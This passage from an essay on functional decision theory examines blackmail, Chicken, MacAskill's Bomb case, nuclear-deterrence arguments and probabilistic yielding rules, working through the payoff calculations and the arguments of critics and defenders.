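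If the chance of termites is p, an agent whose policy is to pay expects to lose p × $1,000,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,000, while an agent whose policy is to refuse expects to lose only p × $1,000,000. The agent's policy determines when she gets a letter but has no effect on the termites, so paying does not prevent the damage. In Mechanical Blackmail, the harm does depend on her policy. A CDT agent correctly refuses to pay in the termite case because she ignores every dependence that isn't causal, and she pays the mechanical blackmailer for the same reason.

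### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

No real blackmailer predicts perfectly. Suppose he is right with probability a, whichever policy the agent has. If her policy is to refuse, there is a probability of 1 − a that he mistakes her for someone who pays, in which case she loses $1,000,000. If her policy is to pay, there is a probability of a that he predicts this, in which case she loses $1,000.

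| Accuracy | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $900 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $990 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $999 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $999.90 |

Refusing is better only when a is greater than 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. An FDT agent would therefore pay a blackmailer who predicts her correctly 99 per cent of the time, though she would take one box in Newcomb's problem from an equally accurate predictor.

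This requirement is far stricter than the one in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where the driver had to predict only slightly better than a coin flip. The hitchhiker pays $1,000 to improve her chance of avoiding a $1,000,000 loss, so paying is worthwhile even if the link between her policy and the driver's decision is weak. The person who refuses blackmail saves $1,000 but accepts some risk of losing $1,000,000, so refusing is worthwhile only if the link is almost perfect.

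Yudkowsky and Soares do a similar calculation, in which the blackmailer always recognises a payer but has a 0.09 per cent chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that he has made a mistake. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011 per cent, which is presumably a slip for 0.11 per cent. Refusing would cost only $110 on average at the printed rate, but $1,100 at 0.11 per cent, which is more than the cost of paying.

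So FDT has no rule against paying blackmailers. The agent refuses when refusing has the lower expected loss, which depends partly on how much the blackmailer chooses to demand. If he asked for $100,000, refusing would be the better policy once he was right more than about 91 per cent of the time. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, she does better to pay any demand up to about $10,100. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a blackmailer who wants just $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the target. Schwarz assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable and that an FDT agent would refuse. But if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she would refuse only if he mistook fewer than about one in a million refusers for payers.

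Defenders can reply that someone who pays once will have to pay again. If other blackmailers hear about her and she can expect five demands instead of one, t rises to 5, and refusing becomes the better policy as long as she could expect fewer than 0.005 threats as a refuser. Schwarz rules out further demands in his case by stipulating that the target will never be in a similar situation again.

A blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses, so starting the program is worthwhile for him only if he is more than 99.9 per cent sure that she will pay. This is the same figure as the accuracy threshold above. But how sure he can be depends on how rare refusers are as well as on how well he can recognise them, so a blackmailer who acts in his own interest may not be accurate enough for refusal to be the better policy.

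In a population of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 would refuse, the blackmailer breaks even if he threatens all 99,000 payers and wrongly threatens 99 refusers. He gains $99 million from the payers and loses $99 million through the refusers. With slightly fewer mistakes, he makes a profit. At the break-even point, a refuser has a 9.9 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $99,000, while a payer loses $1,000. Only when at least half the population would refuse must the blackmailer, to avoid a loss, be accurate enough that refusers lose no more than payers on average. If fewer than one person in 1,001 would refuse, he can profit by blackmailing everyone without making predictions.

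### Threateners who cannot tell targets apart

In Chicken, a driver who is thinking of throwing away his steering wheel may know how drivers in general behave and nothing about the one coming towards him. If he keeps the wheel, suppose he can agree with her to let a coin decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to him. If he throws it away, he gets 5 from a driver who yields and −100 from one who refuses. Let y be the share of drivers who would yield. Throwing away the wheel is better for him when

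5y − 100(1 − y) > 2

This holds when y is greater than 34/35, or about 97 per cent. Above that level he throws the wheel away whoever is coming.

If 99 per cent of drivers yield and one of them starts refusing, the threatener threatens her as often as before, and she now gets −100 each time instead of −1. He relies on a prediction that isn't about her, like the man who threw away his wheel after watching a thousand ordinary motorists. FDT and UDT agents whose decisions affect nobody else's would therefore swerve.

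One driver's policy matters only if the population is right at the threshold. Among 1,000 drivers, the threatener makes the threat if 972 yield but not if 971 do, so her policy makes a difference only if exactly 971 of the others yield. Voters face much the same problem when they wonder whether a single ballot will decide an election, and defenders of LDT answer both worries in the same way.

Other people may be making the same decision for the same reasons. Arbital describes a voter who resembles 900 others and decides by a sufficiently similar procedure. When she considers staying at home, she should imagine all of them staying at home, just as an FDT agent in the prisoner's dilemma imagines her twin making the same choice she does. Yudkowsky and Soares give a smaller example, in which ten agents each decide whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only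 if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone in the group follows CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the others to, whereas a group of FDT agents votes.

This reply can be powerful in Chicken. Suppose a group of agents all decide as she does, and every other driver yields. If the group makes up more than one driver in 35, its members can stop the threats by refusing together, and each then gets 2 instead of −1. Drivers outside the group benefit too, although they would have yielded. If the group is smaller than that, the threats continue and every member who receives one crashes. An agent should refuse only if she is more than about 97 per cent sure that the group is large enough, because she loses 99 if she is wrong and gains 3 if she is right.

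Whether the reply works therefore depends on how many people's decisions vary with hers. Most drivers who swerve do so because they are frightened or because swerving seems obvious, and her reasoning about policies has no bearing on them. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full statement of FDT would need an account of when two algorithms are similar, which they leave for future work. Without one, an agent cannot calculate how many people's decisions vary with hers, and she may be tempted to assume whatever number makes refusing worthwhile. That assumption is safer for software than for people, because many copies of one program may face the same threat. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict.

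Refusers who don't follow LDT can also deter a threatener. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse blackmail because he would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit. Given his preferences, refusing has the better consequences, and blackmailers who know this leave him alone. The advantages of being a refuser therefore don't show that FDT is the right theory of choice. The proud agent does differ from an FDT agent when a blackmailer guesses at random, because he still refuses while the FDT agent pays, and he does worse if only money counts. And if proud people already make up more than a thirty-fifth of drivers, they deter the threatener whatever the LDT agent's policy is.

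Defenders can also argue that threateners will soon learn to tell who refuses. If 98 per cent of drivers yield, someone who threatens everybody averages 2.9. He would average 4.94 if he could identify the refusers and toss a coin with them instead, so a reliable test is worth up to 2.04 to him each time he drives. The refusers would also benefit from the test, since they would get 2 from the coin toss instead of −100 from the crash. Arbital similarly argues that people cannot fully control what their expressions reveal, and that anyone can read the code of a program running in public.

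Yielders are the ones with an interest in spoiling the test, because a yielder who can pass for a refuser gets 2 instead of −1. They will therefore imitate whatever distinguishes refusers, and a threatener who knows this will discount announcements, badges and shows of courage. Refusal protects an agent only if she can show it through signs that yielders can't easily copy, such as a record of actual crashes or source code that the threatener can inspect. A CDT agent who expected many more threats would also want a crash record, for the same reason that she would stop feeding the growling dog. Targets have a related problem when they can't tell who or what is behind the harm they face.

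### Refusal between agents who all predict one another

Arbital discusses threats between agents who know each other's code. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player moves after seeing the first player's move, and either player can also launch a nuclear attack that leaves both with −$100. Otherwise, they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

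Suppose the first player follows CDT and the second follows LDT. The second player can adopt a policy of defecting if the first cooperates and attacking otherwise. The CDT agent reads this policy in the other's code and treats it as a fact about his surroundings. Cooperating gets him nothing and any other move costs him $100, so he cooperates, and the LDT agent gets $3. The CDT agent would have done better not to know the code, because a threat he couldn't read would have had no effect on him. An agent who gives in to threats can therefore have a reason to avoid true information, which Arbital counts as a further argument against giving in.

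When both players follow LDT, the four premises no longer settle whether the target should refuse. They describe a threatener who adjusts to the target's policy, but an LDT threatener could also consider making threats regardless of that policy. Arbital suggests that such agents should end up in one of two equilibria. Either everybody ignores blackmail, or a target who faces extortion usually gives in but brings on the disaster just often enough to make the extortion unprofitable. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has derived either equilibrium from plausible first principles. It adds that a policy that makes threats only slightly unprofitable may not deter a threatener who is unsure of the target's code, if he has a good enough chance of finding someone else who will give in.

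## Whether refusal is rational once the threat is in motion

Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail misjudges only one target in 10,000. Refusing is then the better policy, but an agent who adopts it still has one chance in 10,000 of getting the letter. If the letter arrives, she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, and refusing can't deter the blackmailer, because he has already acted on his guess about her.

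Critics of FDT think she should pay. They can agree that it was better to be someone who would refuse, since a disposition can be worth having even if it sometimes leads to a bad act. Defenders of LDT think she should refuse, because refusing was the best policy before the letter came and the letter doesn't change that.

### Threatening to retaliate

Philosophers had much the same argument about nuclear weapons decades before FDT. The agent in those discussions makes a threat instead of receiving one, but her position is like the refuser's. She plans to retaliate if attacked, because having the plan makes an attack less likely. If she is attacked anyway, retaliating does great harm and comes too late to prevent anything.

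*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Bluffing is too risky, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation's leaders would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but this one also affects what other people do, and if it works, the act never takes place.

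Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good person could not form an intention to retaliate. She can pledge to do it, but she knows that when the time came she would have conclusive reasons not to. To really intend it, she would have to change what she cares about, perhaps through re-education that left her vengeful. Kavka compares this with giving control of the weapons to someone known to want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. The machine could not be reasoned with, and in effect neither could her vengeful later self.

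The same problem arises for an agent who cares only about getting what she wants. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, points out that if her aims are so urgent that it would be morally wrong to pursue them irrationally, it no longer matters whether we call her act immoral or irrational. He agrees with Kavka that someone who thinks it would be rational to pay once the letter has arrived cannot become a refuser just by resolving to refuse.

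David Gauthier took the opposite view in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). According to MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier considered cases where forming an intention maximises an agent's expected utility but carrying it out does not. He held that the intention is rational because forming it maximises expected utility, and that if the intention is rational, so is the act.

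A small calculation shows when forming the intention is worthwhile. Let peace be worth 1 to the nation, an attack followed by retaliation 0, and an attack without retaliation u, which lies between them. If the chance of an attack is x without the intention and y with it, the intention is worth having when

y / x < 1 − u

This is the condition for refusing threats, f / t < c / D, in different symbols. Gauthier held that if the condition is met and the attack comes anyway, the nation is rational to retaliate, even though it gets 0 by retaliating and could have had u by not doing so.

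Dworkin reports in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that Anthony Kenny argued that threatening to use nuclear weapons is impermissible because using them is. Kenny and Gauthier agree that the plan and the act must be judged alike, but Kenny judges the act first, while Gauthier and defenders of LDT start with the plan.

In "Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality" (2001), Derek Parfit attacked Gauthier's inference from the rationality of a plan to the rationality of acting on it. He imagined an agent who has made himself ignore threats, which is sensible if people who know this will leave him alone. Then someone makes a mistake and threatens to blow them both up over some coconuts. If a rational disposition makes the acts it leads to rational, the agent is rational to ignore the threat and die. Parfit thought this was plainly false. He argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational,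 but that the acts that follow are still irrational.

Gauthier later gave up part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he notes that his argument sometimes departs significantly from what he had written before. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, the new theory makes it irrational to act on an intention if doing so would leave one's life worse than if one had never had the intention, and irrational to form an intention that one expects to fail this test.

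Parfit's hitchhiker passes the test in Gauthier's later theory when she pays, because she would still be in the desert if she had never intended to pay. The agent with the blackmail letter fails it if she refuses, because she would have lost $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 if she had never intended to refuse. The theory therefore judges differently two choices that FDT agents make for the same reason. But someone who accepts the test can't form the intention to refuse, so a blackmailer who understands her will send the letter. Defenders of LDT would call that a reason to reject the test, while Parfit could answer that it only shows how useful an irrational disposition can be.

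### Two ways of measuring success

Schwarz objected to FDT in 2018 using the case of the $1 demand. In this case, an FDT agent refuses to pay because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to what she should do, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He also finds it odd that she evaluates refusing by considering situations in which no one has threatened her and she has nothing to refuse.

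A commenter replied that the example is impossible, since a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer can make mistakes. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he didn't think this was the right test. He would rather compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them.

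The two tests give opposite results for the $1,000 demand. Take 10,000 FDT agents and 10,000 CDT agents, and suppose the blackmailer misjudges one agent in each group. One FDT agent gets a letter, refuses, and loses $1,000,000. In the other group, 9,999 CDT agents get letters and pay, losing a total of $9,999,000. The FDT agents lose about a tenth as much in total, but among those who receive a letter, the FDT agent loses a thousand times as much as each CDT agent. Nobody disputes either figure. Schwarz admits he cannot prove his test is better, and says neither side can establish its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

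### Bomb

In the blackmail cases, people may want the target to refuse because they resent the blackmailer or worry about his next victim. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives an example with no blackmailer and no next victim. He calls it Bomb, and it works as follows:

1. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but if there is a bomb in it she will burn slowly to death.
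2. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, she left that box empty.
3. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.
4. The agent can see a bomb in Left. The predictor has also left a note explaining that she expected the agent to take Right.
5. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

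CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent considers what would follow if her decision procedure output "Left". The simulation would almost certainly have output "Left" too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100. She therefore takes Left, although she can see the bomb and knows it will kill her.

Let B be the amount of money that would be as bad for her to lose as burning to death. The policy of taking Left has an expected cost of B divided by a trillion trillion, and the policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore better unless B is more than $100 trillion trillion. The calculation is the same as for Mechanical Blackmail, with $100 as the demand. If the predictor made one mistake in a million, an FDT agent would take Right and pay the $100 if B were more than about $100 million. She does care about dying, and she takes Left only because the predictor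 is so accurate.

MacAskill thinks Bomb refutes FDT because any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each option would give her should take the option that gives her the most. The agent in Bomb knows that she will lose $100 if she takes Right and burn if she takes Left, so she should take Right, whatever other considerations there are.

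For the agent looking into the box, the bomb is much like a boulder that is already rolling. She can see it, she can't argue with it, and nobody will learn anything from how she responds. It differs from a natural boulder because the predictor put it there after forecasting what she would do. If the predictor had tossed a coin to decide where to put bombs, an FDT agent would take Right as readily as anyone. It also differs from a strategic boulder because nobody gains when she pays the $100. An FDT agent still responds to it as she would to a strategic boulder, because she cares only whether her policy affected the prediction.

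MacAskill also argues that the distinction between a natural process and a predictor is too fine to matter so much. In a version of Newcomb's problem, a natural process might make people inclined to take one box and also determine whether there is money in it. An FDT agent would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. If the process were made more complicated, step by step, until it became a predictor, then at some point a tiny physical change would have to switch the agent's choice from two boxes to one. The same would happen if a hillside gradually turned into someone who rolls boulders at people he expects to swerve.

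Commenters replied that tiny changes can alter a choice under any theory. Someone choosing between two hotels on price will switch if a one-penny increase makes the first more expensive than the second. This answers the objection if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, because the advantage of one policy over the other would shrink smoothly to nothing before the agent switched. But FDT doesn't yet include a way to measure those degrees, and MacAskill doubts that there is anything to measure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only where ours doesn't. Whether the two calculators compute the same function depends on what the sign means to the people using it. If there is no fact about which function a machine computes, there may be no fact about whether the predictor ran the agent's decision procedure, and so none about whether her policy affected the bomb.

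One commenter answered that two systems need to correspond only in the respects that matter to the problem, so a simulation that chooses "une boîte" when the agent chooses "one box" is close enough. This answer is convincing for simulations, but less so for a predictor who has only noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Several defenders of FDT accept that an agent facing that predictor should take both boxes.

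### What the simulation saw

In Bomb, MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation saw in Left when it chose a box, and the answer depends on what it saw.

If the predictor's simulation saw an empty Left box, the agent can adopt the policy of taking Left when that box is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the box empty and the agent saves $100. If she sees a bomb, the predictor has made a mistake, and avoiding the bomb doesn't conflict with the output the predictor was trying to forecast. A UDT agent would adopt this policy and so take Right. The case is a problem for her only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

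But then the agent might be the simulation, since the simulation sees what she sees. Some defenders of FDT think this makes taking Left much less strange. A refuser who seems to face a bomb is almost certainly a simulation, and by taking Left she keeps the bomb out of the real person's box.

A commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out that this works only if she cares about the real person. If she cares only about whoever she is now, she should take Right, because a simulation is about to stop existing whatever she chooses, while the real person will burn if she takes Left. A UDT agent can't have such preferences, because she assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is her. Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. The first commenter agreed, but didn't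 know how to respond if she objected that she hadn't actually bound herself.

The critics can also remove the agent's uncertainty about whether she is real. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so an agent who is conscious knows that she is real. Schwarz responded similarly to a forum user called dxu, who had argued that a blackmailed person's own decision determines whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz wrote that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

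### The unlucky gambler

Abram Demski defended FDT in comments on a draft of the critique. He thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to face it, and that we should judge an agent by how well she can expect to do before that process begins. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one in favor of an agent who would take Left leaving with an extra $100. Judging her choice by the rare case in which she burns is like calling a bet foolish because it lost. Another commenter compared it to calling people stupid for boarding a plane that later crashed.

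MacAskill objected that judging choices by the agent's prior would have absurd results. Someone who expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but preferred hummus after tasting both, would still have to order avocado. Demski replied that the policy that looks best in advance is to order whichever one you turn out to prefer. A UDT agent learns from tasting food just as she learns from seeing a boulder in the road. Her refusal to update matters only when something else depends on what she would do after the observation.

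This answers the point about sandwiches, but the comparison with gambling has a weakness. The agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take her money back and a passenger can't get off a plane in mid-air. She is more like a gambler who has seen the dice fall and may still withdraw her bet for a small fee. Demski can correctly reply that bets on those terms wouldn't be available to people who withdraw, but this brings back the disagreement about whether the agent should now do what would have got her the better terms.

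The dispute is over whether a strategy must be what game theorists call subgame-optimal, meaning that it is the best way to continue from every point the game might reach, including points that the strategy itself makes very unlikely. MacAskill and Schwarz keep this requirement. Demski describes UDT, at least for single-player games, as what remains when you drop it and require only that the strategy be best from the start.

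Another commenter suspected that people reject the FDT agent's choice because they are bad at thinking about tiny risks of terrible outcomes. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death, though they take far greater risks whenever they cross a road. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. That would make the example less gruesome, but someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs would still pay $100 to avoid a fine she could see.

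Several commenters also pointed out that the hitchhiker violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays the driver, because by then she is certain that paying will only lose her money. MacAskill proposes using CDT to evaluate dispositions as well as acts, so that being someone who pays can be right even though the act of paying is wrong. The hitchhiker is a problem only for people who want her to pay and also want the agent in Bomb to take Right. Gauthier's later test gives both results, because the hitchhiker is better off than if she had never intended to pay, while the agent who takes Left is worse off than if she had never intended to take it.

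Some of the critics' cases involve situations that are not rare, so they avoid a common reply from defenders of FDT. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a world in which everyone has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes only the people who he expects will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit, and he is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Waking up is very good for them. An FDT agent who wakes cuts off her leg, and her situation is not rare, because nearly everyone who wakes will do the same. The reasoning is the same as in the hitchhiker case, except that she gives up a leg instead of $1,000, and does so after thirty years instead of after a drive to the city. Gauthier's test doesn't rule out cutting off the leg, as long as she is better off with one leg than asleep. People who think only the hitchhiker should pay may be moved by the hitchhiker's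 promise or by gratitude to the driver, but neither affects the FDT calculation.

Schwarz gives a similar case without a predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents chose not to have children, the man would probably never have been born. He values even a miserable existence, so he has children. Schwarz says he can't find even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. One defender replied that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned the same way. That objection is fair if the father's choice must match the son's perfectly, but Schwarz requires only a significant probability of a match.

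### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who can bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. In July 2026, someone sympathetic to LDT proposed resolving the dispute by having her make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed herself to beforehand. She would then act as an FDT agent does, even in situations she never thought about. But when a blackmail letter arrives, she needn't believe that refusing is rational. She may think it a terrible mistake and refuse anyway, out of loyalty to her earlier self.

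A commenter on *Quantum Suicide, Decision Theory, and the Multiverse* similarly said that by the time the letter arrives, the agent has already given up the option of paying, which made the blackmail unlikely. If she finds that she can pay after all, she never made the commitment, and a good predictor would have known that.

This is close to what MacAskill already accepts, since he agrees that it can be right to be the kind of person who does the wrong thing. But it is hard to say what counts as a commitment. Schelling's house buyer had an enforceable contract, whereas the agent in Bomb has only her resolution. If that resolution has made her literally unable to take Right, there is no point in asking what she should do, because she has no more choice than a boulder does. If she can still take Right, the critics will ask why she shouldn't, and Kavka would add that she could not have formed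 the intention to take Left just by pledging to do so.

One reply in defense of the proposal is that people do bind themselves in small ways, as when someone resolves at night to get up early and then does. On this view, whether anyone could keep such a resolution with a bomb in front of her is a question for psychology. She might also value loyalty for its own sake, and more than her life. But then taking Left gives her what she most wants, and a CDT agent with the same preferences would take it too. Schwarz discusses a similar case, a proud man who would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer.

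On the commitment reading, someone who commits today also can't influence a predictor who finished studying her yesterday, just as the CDT agent who rewrites herself at 7 a.m. can't, but an FDT agent refuses that predictor's blackmail too. The proposal's author thinks this difference hardly matters for humans, since nobody has studied them closely enough to forecast their choices in such detail. That may well be right, but then the commitment is also less valuable, because it won't deter blackmailers who can't make such detailed forecasts.

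### When refusing means death

*Quantum Suicide, Decision Theory, and the Multiverse* concerns a fatal version of Mechanical Blackmail, in which the agent must pay $1,000 or die. The argument against refusing is that the scenario begins after the blackmail letter has arrived, so the agent can no longer reach situations in which the blackmailer never sent it, and if she dies, she loses everything she might have gained later.

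The same calculation applies when the threat is death. If dying is as bad for her as losing $10 million, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in 10,000. If she regards death as infinitely bad, she should pay any blackmailer who has even a slight chance of being wrong about her, but she should also never take any risk of death to save money, even the risk of crossing a road. Some commenters denied that death must be the worst outcome, and thought that a person who would accept anything to stay alive is easier to exploit than one who is sometimes prepared to die.

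Others replied that a blackmailer who is paid once can keep demanding more until the target has nothing left, but this doesn't apply if he can make the threat only once.

One commenter suggested that the story is badly posed, because an agent should refuse if her refusal would have prevented the letter and pay if the letter would have come regardless. The commenter compared such an agent to a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by examining its opponent and defects against a rock with "Defect" written on it. This is the distinction between natural and strategic boulders, and she should indeed pay if the letter would have come whatever her policy was. But she can't infer that from the letter's arrival. If she took every letter as proof that her policy made no difference, she would pay every time, and a blackmailer who could foresee this would write to her. Another commenter warned that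 opponents would work out which facts she treats as settled and then arrange for her to learn the ones that suit them.

A commenter also quoted an older example, attributed to a writer called Ziz, in which the case for refusal doesn't depend on an extremely accurate predictor. An emperor likes to set his bear on captives and watch it chase them. A captive who runs has a 25 per cent chance of escaping. One captive shouts that she will stand still, which would spoil the bear's training, and the emperor would let her go if he believed her. He is 99 per cent accurate at reading faces. He tells her he doesn't believe her and opens the cage.

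If the emperor is equally accurate about both kinds of captive, those who would stand still survive 99 per cent of the time, and those who would run survive just under 26 per cent of the time. Standing still is the better policy as long as he is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. But once the bear is loose, a captive is certain to die if she stands still and has a chance if she runs. One commenter found it hard to imagine the state of mind of a captive who feels sure she will stand still and then sees the cage open. If the emperor is right about 99 per cent of people who feel that sure, nearly all of those who saw the cage open went on to run. She can stand still only if she is one of the few he misjudged, and Schwarz and MacAskill think she ought to run in that case.

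The post also includes a claim that people have died from putting FDT into practice. The claim's defender in the comments gives no checkable cases and concedes that FDT may not have been the only cause. Other commenters blamed a misapplication of the theory by people who were already unwell. FDT gives little support to someone who risks her life over a small demand. Even when refusing risks only $1,000,000, under FDT she should pay a $1,000 demand unless the blackmailer predicts her response correctly more than about 99.9 per cent of the time, and real opponents are unlikely to predict people that well.

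## Yielding with a calculated probability

An agent who refuses every threat suffers the full harm whenever someone threatens her in the mistaken belief that she will give in. She could suffer it far less often by giving in most of the time, as long as she refuses often enough that people can't expect to gain by threatening her. Yudkowsky came up with this idea while thinking about unfair bargains, and Samin later applied it to threats in general.

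### The rule

Suppose a threatener gets Y if the target yields, D if she refuses and he carries out the threat, and F if he never threatens her. If she yields with probability p, threatening her is worth pY + (1 − p)D to him on average. He does better to leave her alone when this is less than F, which means that

p < (F − D) / (Y − D)

She yields with a probability just under this limit. A lower probability would also deter him, but she would suffer more harm if he threatened her anyway.

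Suppose the proposer in the Ultimatum Game offers the responder $4 of the $10, but she thinks $5 each is fair. He gets $6 if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, so she should accept with a probability just under 5/6. He then averages slightly less than the $5 he would get by making a fair offer, and she averages about $3.33. If she refused every offer below $5, he would have the same reason to be fair, but she would get nothing from a proposer who honestly believed that $4 was fair.

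A proposer can use the rule too. If he faces the robot that rejects anything below $9, he should offer $9 with a probability just under 5/9. The robot then averages a little less than $5, so nobody gains by building one. The proposer keeps $1 when he gives in, so he averages about 56 cents.

In Chicken, the threatener is the driver who throws away his steering wheel. Y is 5, D is −100 and F is 2, which he could have got from the coin toss, so the limit is 102/105, or 34/35 (about 97 per cent). Threatening strangers becomes worthwhile when the share of drivers who yield rises above the same figure, because one driver who swerves with probability 34/35 gives him the same odds as a stranger from a population in which 34 out of 35 drivers swerve.

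If she swerves exactly 97 per cent of the time, he averages 1.85 and she averages −3.97. She would get −1 if she always swerved and −100 if she never did. Samin stresses how much better swerving 97 per cent of the time is than never swerving. But once he has thrown away the wheel, she does 2.97 worse on average than if she swerved for certain, and against a natural boulder she would lose that 2.97 without gaining anything.

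The extra loss is worth accepting if it prevents enough threats. Without a threat she gets 2 from the coin toss, so each threat lowers her expected payoff by 3 if she always swerves, 5.97 if she swerves 97 per cent of the time, and 102 if she never swerves. Swerving 97 per cent of the time therefore beats always swerving if it halves the number of threats, while never swerving would have to prevent about 97 per cent of them to do so.

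The difference is even larger in Mechanical Blackmail. The target can pay just under 1,000 times in 1,001, which costs her about $2,000 per letter on average, half of it from the rare refusals. This policy beats always paying if the blackmailer predicts her correctly more than about 67 per cent of the time, whereas outright refusal requires 99.9 per cent. But she is also much harder to predict, since he has to distinguish someone who pays 999 times in 1,000 from someone who always pays.

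### From unfair bargains to threats

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considered two agents who can read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma four times. If both always cooperate, each gets 12, and if both always defect, each gets 8. One agent might insist on defecting once while the other always cooperates, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. The second agent would get more by accepting than from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thought it should refuse, because anyone who could see that it would accept this bargain would never offer it a better one.

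He suggested that she accept an unfair bargain only if it leaves the other player worse off than a fair one would. If she thinks 12 each is fair, she can agree to 10 for herself and 11 for the other player, but not to 11 for herself and 13 for the other player. The first bargain gives her one point less than the second, but under this rule the other player gains nothing by exaggerating what he is owed.

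This only works if such a bargain is available. A commenter on the 2013 post noticed that she could create one by randomising. If she accepts the split of 11 and 13 with 80 per cent probability, and both get 8 otherwise, she averages 10.4 and he averages 12. Another commenter objected that he then loses nothing by making the demand, and the reply was that she could leave him with slightly less than his fair share. The size of this penalty hardly matters if he calculates exactly, but there has to be one because, as another commenter pointed out, an opponent who gets the same either way might choose whatever hurts her most.

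Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* builds the penalty into a formula. The responder accepts an offer of q dollars, where q is less than 5, with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly $5 whatever he offered. With it, he averages about $4.99 if he offers $4 and $4.97 if he offers $1.

In Planecrash, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, children learn the rule by dividing 12 sweets. Some worked harder to earn the sweets, so the children honestly disagree about what is fair. When a die roll requires one child to reject another's offer, neither sees this as a punishment, because both know the rule and know that exaggerating would have gained them nothing.

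Samin's 2024 post, also available as a paper, extends the rule to every game with threats or ultimatums. The players first try to find and agree on a fair split, and if one insists on more, the other applies the rule. The response doesn't depend on whether the player insisting on more has already committed to it, so a player bound to offer $4 gets the same response as one who chose to offer it.

### Threateners with little to lose

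The limit depends only on the threatener's payoffs, so a threatened driver who would lose 100 in a crash should swerve as often as one who would lose 100,000.

This has harsh results when a crash barely hurts the threatener. Suppose his car is so well padded that he gets 1.9 from a crash, compared with 2 from the coin toss. The limit is then 0.1/3.1, or about 3 per cent. If he threatens her anyway, she crashes about 97 per cent of the time and averages about −97, while he averages almost what he would get without the threat. The rule is better for her than always swerving only if it prevents about 97 per cent of threats.

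If a crash left him with 2 instead of 1.9, he would lose nothing by threatening her, and no policy of hers could deter him. His statement would then be a warning, and she should swerve every time. A difference of 0.1 in his payoffs takes her from hardly ever swerving to always swerving. That would be reasonable if she knew his payoffs exactly, but she never will, and a slight error risks a crash. An agent who chose the policy with the best expected results would have to weigh that risk against her own losses, and she would probably start swerving well before his loss from a crash reached zero.

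She can also make the opposite mistake. If she thinks his payoff from a crash is −100 when it is really −20, she swerves 97 per cent of the time when the true limit is 88 per cent. He averages 4.25 from threatening her, so her policy gives him a reason to do it, and she still crashes in 3 per cent of cases. Samin advises an agent with partial information to choose a probability low enough that she is certain it doesn't reward threats. But each percentage point by which she lowers it reduces her average payoff by 0.99 whenever someone threatens her.

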